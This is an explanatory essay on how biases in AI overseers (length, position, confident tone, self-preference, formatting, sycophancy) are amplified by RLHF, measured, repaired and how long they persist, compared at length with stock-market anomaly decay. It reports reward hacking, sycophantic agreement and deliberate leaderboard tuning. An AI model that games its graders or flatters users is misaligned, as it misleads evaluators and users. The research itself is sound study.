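# How long exploitable biases in AI overseers last after they are found

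## Overseers, their biases and how they are repaired

A large language model first learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in a second stage, called post-training. In much of this stage, the model answers requests, a grader, called the overseer, scores each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. Developers also use overseers to evaluate finished models.

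A short program can often grade arithmetic or code by checking the result. Nobody can write such a program for a condolence letter or an explanation of a tax rule, so an overseer has to judge those, and overseers make systematic errors. Training tends to turn those errors into habits of the model. Developers notice some of the habits, trace them back to the overseer, and try to repair it.

### Human raters, LLM judges and reward models

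A human rater typically reads a request and two answers, then marks which answer is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". AI companies mostly buy this work from data vendors and agree on long written instructions with them. One human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). A small contract might involve weekly deliveries for six weeks, with the first weeks spent largely on calibration.

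An LLM judge is a language model used in place of a human rater. Developers either write it a prompt explaining how to grade or fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of grading. Each comparison then costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but not the bias.

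A reward model is also built from a language model, but it writes nothing. It reads a request and an answer and puts out a single number. Developers need it because training calls for far more grades than people can supply. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe led to ChatGPT, the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 requests and then did all the grading itself. (Some of the literature calls both kinds of machine overseer "judges": Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, speak of generative judges, which write out a verdict, and discriminative judges, which only give a score.)

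### From comparisons to a score

Raters say which of two answers is better, and the reward model has to give each answer a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired contests. It gives every answer a score $r$ and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The chance is 50% if the gap is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2.

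To train the reward model, the developer shows it labelled pairs and adjusts its internal weights so that this formula makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The training minimises $-\log P$ for the answer the rater chose. A pair that the model ranks correctly by one point contributes a loss of 0.31, and a pair it ranks wrongly by one point contributes 1.31, so wrongly ranked pairs have more influence on how the weights change.

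This procedure reproduces biases in the labels. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. The score gap that corresponds to a 60% preference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, so a well-fitted reward model will score the longer answer about 0.4 points higher. Because the model is fitting the labels correctly, more labels from the same raters would only make the estimate of this gap more precise.

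### Why training picks up biases that nobody is looking for

The model in training is the policy. Its developers want a high average score, but they also want to keep what the model could already do, so they charge it for drifting. In symbols, with $x$ for the request and $y$ for the answer, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

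The first term is the average score, and the second is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the penalty for each answer separately. If the policy now gives an answer ten times as often as the reference model did, the penalty lowers that answer's score by $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$ points. The whole process of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to them and training the policy against its scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

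In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of requests and the reward model scores them. An update then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. The update depends only on the score, so an answer that won because it was longer is reinforced in the same way as one that won because it was more accurate. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) reduce the mechanism to two conditions. The policy has to produce the flawed pattern at least occasionally, and the judge has to reward it. This can happen without anyone knowing that the flaw exists and without the model planning to use it.

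Small biases can have large effects this way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution of the objective above, the policy that training would reach if it ran to perfection:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the length bonus of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by $e^{4}$, about 55. If the reference model wrote long and short answers equally often, the ideal policy writes long ones 98% of the time, even though raters favored them only 60–40. With $\beta$ at 1, the same bonus multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so a strong KL penalty does limit a bias, but it limits real improvement in the same proportion. Actual training runs stop short of the ideal policy, so these figures show the direction of the effect and roughly how it scales.

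Wolf and colleagues describe a further difficulty. The reward model learned from answers that an earlier version of the policy wrote. As training changes the policy, it starts to write answers unlike any in the labelled data, and the reward model's scores for those answers are extrapolations. Some errors therefore have no visible effect until the policy starts writing the kinds of answers they affect, and inspecting the original labels wouldn't reveal them.

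The score an overseer gives is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the true reward. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy until performance on the true reward is poor. Often the true reward rises at first and then falls while the proxy keeps climbing, a pattern Lambert discusses as over-optimisation. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy scores well even on new requests, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

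Exploitation means any rise in score that comes from an overseer's bias and not from better answers, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition is neutral, although the word "exploitation" suggests a culprit almost as much as "hacking" does.

### When a developer does it on purpose

Sometimes a developer exploits an overseer's bias deliberately. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes produce a ranking that companies advertise. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. LMArena, which runs the site, then said that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the entry's answers as longer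 and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site in the lead-up to the Llama 4 release.

Deliberate tuning and blind training can both produce long, heavily formatted answers, but there is reason to expect them to respond differently when a bias is repaired. A developer tuning to a leaderboard can read that the site has started to correct for length and immediately begin exploiting whatever the correction missed. Blind training exploits another weakness only if the policy happens to write an answer that triggers it. Many common practices fall between the two. For example, a team that trains ten candidate models and keeps the one an LLM judge scores highest may not intend to exploit anything, but its choice favours the candidate that best fits the judge's biases.

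### Six biases

A bias is a systematic error that depends on something other than the quality of the answer. Zhou and colleagues distinguish it from plain judgment error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it can't do the arithmetic has made an error, while a judge that accepts 7 only when the answer is worded confidently has a bias. The distinction matters because only a bias gives training a feature that raises scores across many unrelated requests.

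Most of the examples below adapt the toy question that Zhou and colleagues use, whether 0.9 or 0.11 is the larger number. (It is 0.9.)

| Bias | What earns the extra score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words | A paragraph of working that ends at 0.11 beats a bare "0.9". |
| Position | Place in the comparison | Whichever answer comes first wins, even after someone swaps the two. |
| Confident tone | Sounding certain | "Undoubtedly 0.11" beats "0.9, I think". |
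| Self-preference | Coming from the judge's own model | A judge ranks its own model's answer above an equally good one from a rival. |
| Formatting | Headings, bold type, lists | "0.11" in bold under a heading beats "0.9" in plain text. |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with the user | The user believes 0.11 is larger, and "You are absolutely right" beats the correction. |

Most of these features carry some information about quality, which makes the biases toward them awkward to remove. A longer answer is sometimes longer because it contains more, confident writers are sometimes confident because they know the subject, and users are often right. An overseer that ignored length altogether would lose some of this information. Position is the exception, since the order in which two answers appear carries no information about the quality of either.

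### The kinds of repair

The most direct repair is to tell raters about the bias. A developer who learns that raters favour long answers can add a paragraph on padding to the rating instructions. This affects only labels collected afterwards, and it works only for biases that somebody thought to write down. Lambert observes that sycophancy reflects human tendencies that often lie outside the criteria anyone would think to give raters, while verbosity and formatting habits are easier to detect and correct in training.

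Developers can also relabel and retrain, a cycle known as iterated RLHF. They collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and train the policy again. This is slow when the labels come from people, because labelling contracts run for weeks. In a quicker variant that uses synthetic labels, Zhou and colleagues deliberately generate bad answers that carry a chosen bias and train the judge to mark them down. Wolf and colleagues raise the open question of whether the full cycle cures the exploitation, merely postpones it, or sets it off again in another form.

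Developers can try to correct an LLM judge's biases with much less work by rewriting its prompt, which takes minutes. Lambert reprints a prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, that instructs the judge to avoid position biases and not to let the length of the answers influence it. The developer still has to test whether the judge's scores follow the prompt.

Another approach corrects the overseer's scores statistically without changing the overseer. For position bias, the developer can get each verdict twice, once with the answers in each order, and combine the results. For length bias, the developer can estimate from a sample of scored answers how much the score rises with each extra word, then subtract that amount per word. Lamparth and colleagues write the general form as $r' = r - g\,\phi$, where $r$ is the original score, $r'$ is the corrected score, $\phi$ is a feature such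 as length, and $g$ is an estimate of how strongly that feature affects the overseer's score.

A length penalty has a similar form, but the developer chooses its size instead of estimating it. Lamparth and colleagues use a version in which the training score becomes $r - \lambda n/100$, where $n$ is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). With $\lambda$ at 4, the penalty lowers the score by four points for every hundred tokens, whether they contain padding or a necessary step of the argument.

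The last kind of repair edits the reward model's internals. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from them. Fein and colleagues feed a reward model wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers, average the activations for each group, and use the difference between the averages as the direction that represents wordiness. Before the model scores an answer, they remove the part of the answer's activations that lies along that direction. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a finer-grained version, which finds the individual neurons whose activity tracks a feature such as length and changes their activity, so that the model scores two answers roughly as if they did not differ in that feature.

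All of these repairs change the overseer or its scores, but they don't change a policy that has already trained on the old scores. A model that learned to write long answers keeps writing them until someone retrains it. Retraining creates the same pressure to exploit the overseer's biases, though the overseer is now slightly different.

After a developer finds a length bias, repairs it by one of these routes and retrains the policy, the policy may stop exploiting the bias. It may also continue to a lesser degree that no further effort eliminates, err in the opposite direction, exploit a different bias, or return to the original one later. No study has followed a set of overseer biases from discovery to disappearance, so any estimate of how long they last has to combine partial evidence from AI systems with evidence from older settings, such as stock markets and professional sport, where a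 bias became public and people had time to react.

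## What it means for a bias to persist

A bias can persist in an overseer, in the models trained against it, or in the damage those models do, and it may fade from one before the others. Susceptibility is how far an overseer's score moves when only the irrelevant feature changes. Exploitation is the extra score a policy gains from the bias. Harm is the resulting loss of true reward. Testing an overseer takes far fewer resources than training a model against it, so published claims of a successful repair often rest on susceptibility alone. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairs and found that 13 did not measure whether an optimised policy's answers got better or worse.

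### Testing susceptibility

Long answers differ from short ones in more than length, so comparing their average scores doesn't isolate a length bias. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, treat susceptibility as a causal effect:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\right]$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_0$ are two versions of one answer to the request $x$, identical except that $y_1$ has the feature. Nobody has perfect pairs like this, so researchers make approximate ones by inserting the feature into an answer.

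For most of the biases they test, Zhou and colleagues start from pairs of answers that people have already ranked. A language model rewrites the better answer to weaken the feature and the worse answer to add it. A stronger model then rereads each pair, and the researchers discard any in which the rewriting changed which answer is really better. The judge under test gives a verdict on the pair before and after the rewriting, and its reversal rate is

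$$\frac{\text{verdicts right before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts right before}}$$

Counting only verdicts that started out right excludes errors due to incompetence but not noise, since an erratic judge flips some verdicts whatever anyone inserts. Zhou and colleagues therefore also count flips in the other direction. For one reward model they found 288 flips from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, which leaves little that is clearly bias. They also record the better answer's average lead in score, which shrank from 9.15 to 8.54 points for the same model. A shrinking lead matters even where no verdict flips, because training uses the score itself.

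The rewriting can also mislead. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite texts, and it corrects typos without being asked. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be zero. Comparing originals with rewrites gave a spurious penalty for vowels because only the originals had typos. Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite back and compare the two rewritten versions, which both have their typos fixed. With this correction, the vowel effect was near zero. On real reward models, the correction also removed much of the apparent length bias, and it showed that a reward model built to be less biased towards length had improved less than it seemed.

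Even a clean measurement of an overseer's sensitivity to a feature doesn't show whether that sensitivity is a mistake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 100 manufactured pairs per feature. Models chose the version reformatted as a list 89.5% of the time, but reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people mostly preferred the lists too. By contrast, LLM judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Human agreement is an imperfect standard, though, when human raters are one of the overseers in question.

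### From susceptibility to exploitation and harm

How much a policy gains from a bias depends on the policy as well as the overseer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the dependence for the ideal policy of the previous section. If the reference model's answers show the feature with probability $p$, training changes that probability by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

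where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the feature and $m_0$ the average over answers without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero for a model that always or never shows the feature, and then there is nothing for training to amplify.

The length bonus in the previous section, which makes $m_1$ about 55 times $m_0$, raised a reference model's share of long answers from 50% to 98%. The same bonus raises a starting share of 1% to about 36%, and one of 0.1% to about 5%, although the reward model is equally susceptible in every case.

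An overseer's susceptibility to a bias does at least predict whether selecting answers by its scores will increase or reduce the biased behaviour. Shapira and colleagues measured whether a reward model favoured agreeing with a user's false belief on each request. They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the requests where the reward model favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others.

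Models trained against a biased judge start to exploit the bias at very different times, and in some runs they never do. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in an LLM judge by having a second judge add a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature. The feature was either particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained a small model with each bonus on two sets of tasks, making eight runs. In six runs the model came to exploit the bonus, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two it never did, probably because it hardly ever produced the feature by chance. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports that when models learned to favour option A, the timing and strength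 of the habit also varied, both between models and between runs of the same model with different random seeds.

Because Wang and colleagues kept the clean score separate from the bonus, they could also measure harm separately from exploitation. On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus. It scored 44.4 when trained with a bonus for particular words, so it exploited the judge and still improved. It scored only 36.1 when trained with a bonus for self-praise. The two bonuses were the same size, but the first left the model 3 points below its score from training without a bonus, and the second left it 11 points below. Nobody has the clean score outside such an experiment, which is the main reason exploitation and harm are so much harder to track than susceptibility.

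### Four dates to count from

Measuring how long a bias lasted also requires a starting point and an end point. The start could be when someone finds the bias or when someone makes it public, and the end could be when the developer repairs the overseer or when no model in use shows the behaviour any more. Suppose that a laboratory notices a length bias in January, a paper describes it in April, the laboratory repairs its reward model in June, and it withdraws its last long-winded model in December of the following year. The bias lasted two months if we count from publication to repair, but 23 months if we count from discovery to the withdrawal of the last model.

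The dates need not come in that order, and exploitation usually starts before any of them. A developer can repair a bias without ever disclosing it, and a public bias can go unrepaired for years. Publication is the natural starting point for stock-market anomalies, because that is when most traders can begin to compete the profit away. Publishing an overseer's bias could either reduce or increase its exploitation. A paper on a judge's bias toward bold type, for example, helps both people who want to fix the judge and people who want to win a leaderboard. The last date may never arrive for a model whose weights anyone can download, because old copies stay in use.

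### Remaining share and half-life

Let $E(t)$ be the exploitation of a bias at time $t$ after the chosen starting date, measured as average extra score. The remaining share is

$$S(t) = \frac{E(t)}{E(0)}$$

and the half-life is the time $h$ at which $S(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. If exploitation shrinks by the same proportion every month, $S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$, and a single later measurement is enough to work out $h$.

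That calculation goes badly wrong when exploitation levels off above zero. With a floor $f$, the share follows

$$S(t) = f + (1-f)\,2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is now the half-life of only the part that decays. Suppose the floor is 40% and the rest halves every three months. After three months 70% remains. Someone who assumed decay to zero would infer a half-life of just under six months and predict that 6% would remain after two years. The true figure would still be 40%. With a floor of 50% or more, the share never falls below half, and the bias has no half-life in the ordinary sense at all. So an estimate of persistence needs at least two numbers, the floor and the speed of approach to it, and that takes several measurements spread over time.

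The share also depends on what $E$ measures. Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired reward models by training them further on pairs that marked the feature-laden answer as worse. This repair reduced average disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, leaving 82% of it. On the same features, it reduced the average gap between how often models and people chose the feature-laden version from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, leaving 49%. Both results measure susceptibility, so neither gives the share of exploitation that a policy trained on the repaired models would retain.

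### Biases that shrink without any repair

A bias can seem to fade when nothing has changed except the measurement. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, reduce the problem to one line:

$$\text{reported effect} = \text{true effect} + \text{author error} + \text{sampling error}$$

The errors may average out to zero across all the effects that researchers measure, but not across the published ones, because an error that inflates an effect helps make the finding striking enough to publish.

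Suppose researchers test many features of a judge, each of which really shifts its verdicts by 5 percentage points, and their measurements have a standard error of 5 points. If they publish only results above 10 points, the published effects will average about 12.6 points. New measurements of those features will average about 5 points, so 60% of the bias would seem to have vanished since publication even though the judge had not changed.

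For stock anomalies, Chen and Zimmermann estimate a modest distortion of 10–15% of the published returns, and no more than 26%. They warn that results in this field may be unusually reliable because its data are shared and its methods standardised. Research on overseer biases is younger and less uniform, so there is no good reason to assume its early figures are as reliable.

Early studies overstated self-preference, the tendency of AI judges to favor their own answers, mainly because they lacked a necessary comparison. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) examined only cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. They replaced it with an equally wrong answer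 from another model and asked the judge again. Judges often chose that answer too, apparently because they found the question hard and were partly guessing. In repeats of four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models each picked sets of 20 plot and style constraints for a story from a shared list, then graded the sets without knowing who had picked them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher marks on average, but the effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. However, when the researchers labelled a set "your own selection",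 it scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than when they attributed it to another model, regardless of who had picked it. This is a bias related to self-preference, and it depends on the label.

The practical defence against luck is to measure a bias twice before repairing it, the second time on fresh data, and to use the second figure as $E(0)$. This wouldn't have helped with self-preference, because measuring again by the old method would have repeated the mistake.

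### Telling the outcomes apart

When a repair doesn't simply end the exploitation, the possible outcomes leave different traces.

| Outcome | The repaired bias | What else distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder | Exploitation falls, then levels off above zero | The direction is unchanged |
| Overcorrection | The overseer errs in the opposite direction, or ignores useful information | Good answers that have the feature now lose |
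| Displacement | Exploitation falls | Exploitation of another bias rises because of the repair |
| Return | Exploitation or the habit falls, then rises again | It takes at least three measurements to see |

They can occur together, as when a length penalty makes answers too short and also more boastful. Displacement is the hardest to establish, because policies drift in many ways during training anyway. It takes a comparison with a policy trained for just as long on the unrepaired overseer. (Lamparth and colleagues build a formal classification on that comparison.)

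These definitions are hard to apply in some cases, such as when a judge no longer rewards length but a policy still writes long answers. Strictly, exploitation has ended, because length no longer raises the score. If nobody has retrained the policy, this is a delay between the third and fourth dates, not a remainder. But retraining may not end it. With the length bonus at zero, the ideal policy writes long answers exactly as often as the reference model does, so if a developer uses the old long-winded model as the reference, the policy will keep writing long answers even though the bias is gone. Testing the judge directly distinguishes this case from a remainder.

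If nobody optimises against a biased judge, its rankings may still be wrong, but $E(0)$ is zero and the remaining share is undefined. It is easy to wrongly assume that nobody is optimising against a judge, because picking among finished models by its score already counts as optimisation.

A bias can also reverse. Older tests found that LLM judges preferred longer answers, but Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found that GPT-4o gave padded answers slightly lower marks than clean ones, 8.78 against 9.12 out of 10. This is not enough to show overcorrection, because their judge marked answers one at a time against a rubric that stressed relevance, while many older tests had judges compare two answers. Padding can also make an answer worse, in which case a slightly lower mark is correct. Lamparth and colleagues provide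 a clearer example. They retested a published length correction on five reward models and found that, across all answers, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which is close to ideal. But when they compared answers to the same request, on one of the two benchmarks, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

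Finally, a model's verbal habit can return because a different training signal rewards it. Suppose raters reward "You're absolutely right", the developer retrains the raters, and the phrase fades. A year later, the developer adds users' thumbs-up clicks to the training score, and the phrase comes back. The raters' bias has not returned, so a half-life calculated for it would still be valid. But the behaviour has returned, and the definition of return covers both the bias and the behaviour, because users who are flattered instead of corrected are no better off when the flattery has a new cause.

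## How stock-market anomalies decay after publication

A stock-market anomaly is a published pattern in stock returns that lets investors earn more than standard theory predicts. Financial economists have tracked hundreds of anomalies for long enough to distinguish how fast these extra returns shrink from the level at which they stop shrinking. An anomaly caused by mispricing is much like a bias in an AI overseer, because the price responds to something other than what the company is worth, and people who know this can profit.

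### Long-short portfolios

Researchers usually measure an anomaly with an imaginary portfolio. Each month they rank stocks by some characteristic, buy the fifth of stocks at one end of the ranking, and sell short the fifth at the other end. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. The return of this long-short portfolio is the return of the stocks it buys minus that of the stocks it sells short. A general rise or fall in the market affects both sides and mostly cancels out.

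One of the best-known anomalies uses the ratio of a company's accounting value to its market value. Stocks that look cheap by this ratio have tended to return more than stocks that look expensive. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) puts the gap at 0.96% a month from 1963 to 1990, the years covered by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's 1992 paper on the anomaly. From 1991 to 2021 the gap was 0.62% a month, about 65% as large.

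### Before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 such portfolios from 80 academic studies and followed them to 2013. They split each portfolio's history at two dates: the end of the data that the original researchers had used, and the month in which a journal printed the paper. To measure the changes, they fitted

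$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1 S_{it} + \beta_2 P_{it} + e_{it}$$

where $R_{it}$ is the return of portfolio $i$ in month $t$. $S_{it}$ is 1 between the two dates and 0 otherwise, and $P_{it}$ is 1 after publication and 0 before. The term $\alpha_i$ gives every portfolio its own starting level, so the regression compares each anomaly with itself.

| Period | Average length | Mean monthly return | Change in the regression |
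|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | −0.150 points, or 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | −0.337 points, or 58% |

The percentages are the regression's changes divided by the original mean of 0.582. (The plain averages in the table imply declines of 31% and 55%, because they count every anomaly equally, however short its record.)

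McLean and Pontiff attribute the 32-point gap between the two declines to publication. Luck in the original sample should disappear as soon as the sample ends, so it can explain the 26% decline but not the further fall. Some investors read working papers and start trading before the journal comes out, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck and 32 points as a lower limit on the effect of publication. This reasoning assumes that nothing else was shrinking the returns over time, and much of the later dispute concerns that assumption.

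There are other signs that traders read the journals. In the original samples, the fraction of shares borrowed by short sellers was 0.143 percentage points higher for stocks the strategies sell than for stocks the strategies buy. After publication, the gap was 0.315 points wider, making it about three times its original size. Trading volume in the affected stocks rose by about 19%.

Publication also changed which anomalies moved together. Before publication, an anomaly's returns rose and fell with those of other unpublished anomalies (a coefficient of 0.75) and had no relation to those of published ones. After publication, the link with unpublished anomalies almost disappeared, and the coefficient on published ones rose by 0.65. This is probably because the same funds hold many of the published strategies, so money entering or leaving those funds moves all of them at once.

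Anomalies with higher original returns lost more after publication, but about the same proportion. The estimates imply that an anomaly that had earned 1% a month lost 0.55 percentage points and one that had earned 0.2% lost 0.11, roughly 55% in both cases. The larger drops are what one would expect if traders went after the most profitable anomalies, but they fit luck equally well, since returns inflated by luck would also fall furthest.

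### How fast returns fall, and where they stop

Chen and Zimmermann traced the decline for 207 predictors, counting from the end of the original sample. Returns were about 25% lower after three years, 40% lower after five and 50% lower after ten. If returns were decaying towards zero at a constant rate, each figure would give a half-life through

$$h = \frac{t \ln 2}{-\ln S(t)}$$

where $S(t)$ is the share that remains after $t$ years.

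| Years since the sample ended | Share remaining | Implied half-life | Half-life with the date corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 7.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 5 | 60% | 6.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 10 | 50% | 10 years | 8.5 years |

The last column adjusts for the use of trailing averages. The figure for year three averages the three years up to that point, so it describes the middle of that period, a year and a half after the sample ended. Moving every figure back by a year and a half gives half-lives that lengthen at each step.

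If the return had decayed at a constant rate, the half-life would have been the same every time. With a half-life of seven years, 37% of the return would have remained at year ten, but half did. The formula with a floor from the previous section reproduces all three figures to within about two points if 49% of the return is permanent and the rest halves every year and a half. This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because the curve has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three observations.

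McLean and Pontiff's data also suggest that the decline stops before returns reach zero. From the sixth year after publication onwards, returns averaged 42% of their original mean. Their single-year estimates vary too much to show the shape of the decline, with 26% remaining in the fourth year and 65% in the fifth. In Chen and colleagues' longer data, returns fall for about five years after the sample ends and then flatten out for the next five. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) treats as established that anomaly returns decline after publication but remain economically large.

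Chen and Zimmermann attribute about 12 points of the 50-point decline to luck in the original samples. By that estimate, the true starting level was 88 rather than 100, so the remaining 50 was 57% of the true level.

The choice of starting date also matters, because a half-life counted from the journal date would miss much of the decay. In McLean and Pontiff's collection, the journal article appeared an average of 56 months after the sample ended. If the gap was similar for Chen and Zimmermann's predictors, most of the ten-year decline had happened by about the time of publication. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found that performance began to fall about a year and a half before the journal date, when preprints were presumably circulating.

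### Why traders leave some of the profit

Arbitrage, in the loose sense used in this literature, is trading that profits from a wrong price and thereby corrects it. If an anomaly earns 0.6% a month and trading on it costs 0.25%, funds will add money until the return falls to 0.25%, leaving about 42% of the anomaly in place. Economists call obstacles such as trading costs limits to arbitrage.

The obvious costs include commissions, the gap between buy and sell prices, and fees for borrowing shares. A large fund also moves the price against itself as it buys. Another cost is the risk that a stock moves unexpectedly for reasons unrelated to the anomaly, which limits how much of it a prudent trader will hold. McLean and Pontiff tested five measures of cost and an index that combines them. By five of these six measures, portfolios of stocks that are cheap to trade and hold earned significantly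 less after publication than portfolios of costly ones. The risk of individual stocks was the strongest measure.

Many anomalies are concentrated in stocks that are expensive to trade. In Chen and Zimmermann's data, leaving out very small companies cuts the original returns by about 25%, and weighting companies by size cuts them by about 35%. QuantPedia's *The Capacity of Equity Anomalies* (2026) summarises Avramov and colleagues' estimates of how much money each of 35 anomalies and related strategies could absorb before trading costs consumed the profit. Among the long-short strategies that could absorb any, the median capacity was $1.53 billion, not much more than the $1.1 billion that the median hedge fund manages. At $10 billion, a strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners would lose 1.6% a month from the effect of its own trades on prices alone.

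The floor could reflect risk rather than error. If the stocks that earn more are also riskier, the extra return compensates investors for bearing that risk, and publicity gives them no reason to trade it away. Chen and colleagues tested this by sorting 199 published predictors according to the explanation in the original papers. The 36 that the papers attributed to risk should have held up best, but they lost about 71% of their return after the sample ended, compared with 42% for the others. Although the difference between the groups is only marginally significant, the decline in the risk group is clear, so the usual risk explanations don't account well for the returns that survive.

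The floor now seems to be much lower than 50% for large companies. According to *What Useful Alphas?* (2026), the median anomaly earned about 0.48% a month through 2005 and 0.19% afterwards. Among large stocks after 2005 it earned 0.07%, and a third of the anomalies made no money. Some of the drop from 0.48% to 0.07% comes from switching to large stocks, where anomalies were always weaker, rather than from the passage of time. Even so, the 50% floor averages over very different cases.

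### Luck, publication or cheaper trading

Luck accounts for about a quarter of the decline by Chen and Zimmermann's estimate (12 points out of 50), and for at most a little under half by McLean and Pontiff's (26 points out of 58). The 26 has a standard error of around 10 points because the periods between sample and publication are so short. One argument for the lower figure is that anomaly returns are almost uncorrelated from one month to the next, so a decline due to luck should be complete within months. A decline that is still under way after five years must have another cause. McLean and Pontiff even found no drop in the first twelve months after the samples ended, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on luck, although one year of data is noisy.

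To see how portfolios chosen by pure luck perform later, Chen and colleagues built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in stocks' ticker symbols, for instance by buying every stock whose symbol starts with one letter and shorting those that start with another. They kept the portfolios whose average past return was more than twice its standard error, the usual statistical standard. These portfolios earned about nothing afterwards, whereas published anomalies kept about half their return, so most of the anomalies were real.

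Falck and colleagues attribute more of the decline to luck. Across 72 anomalies, they found that the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, fell by 43% after publication. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in this decline between anomalies, with each later year adding about five percentage points to the expected decline. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or heavy dependence on a few extreme observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit an anomaly explained almost nothing more.

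This result is weaker evidence against the trading explanation than it sounds. On their own, the trading measures explained 11% of the variation and the overfitting measures explained 15%, not a large difference. The strongest predictor, the year, fits both explanations, because later researchers may have searched harder for lucky patterns and later traders had more money and faster computers. Falck and colleagues also point out that performance worsened very quickly around publication, perhaps faster than new money could have arrived, which counts against the trading explanation.

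Anomalies that nobody published pose a more serious challenge to the role of publication. Chen and colleagues had a program combine accounting variables into about 29,000 ratios, without using any theory. For each published predictor, they selected the ratios that had also passed the usual statistical test over the same years. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns on average and the selected ratios kept 51%, and the two groups declined at about the same speed.

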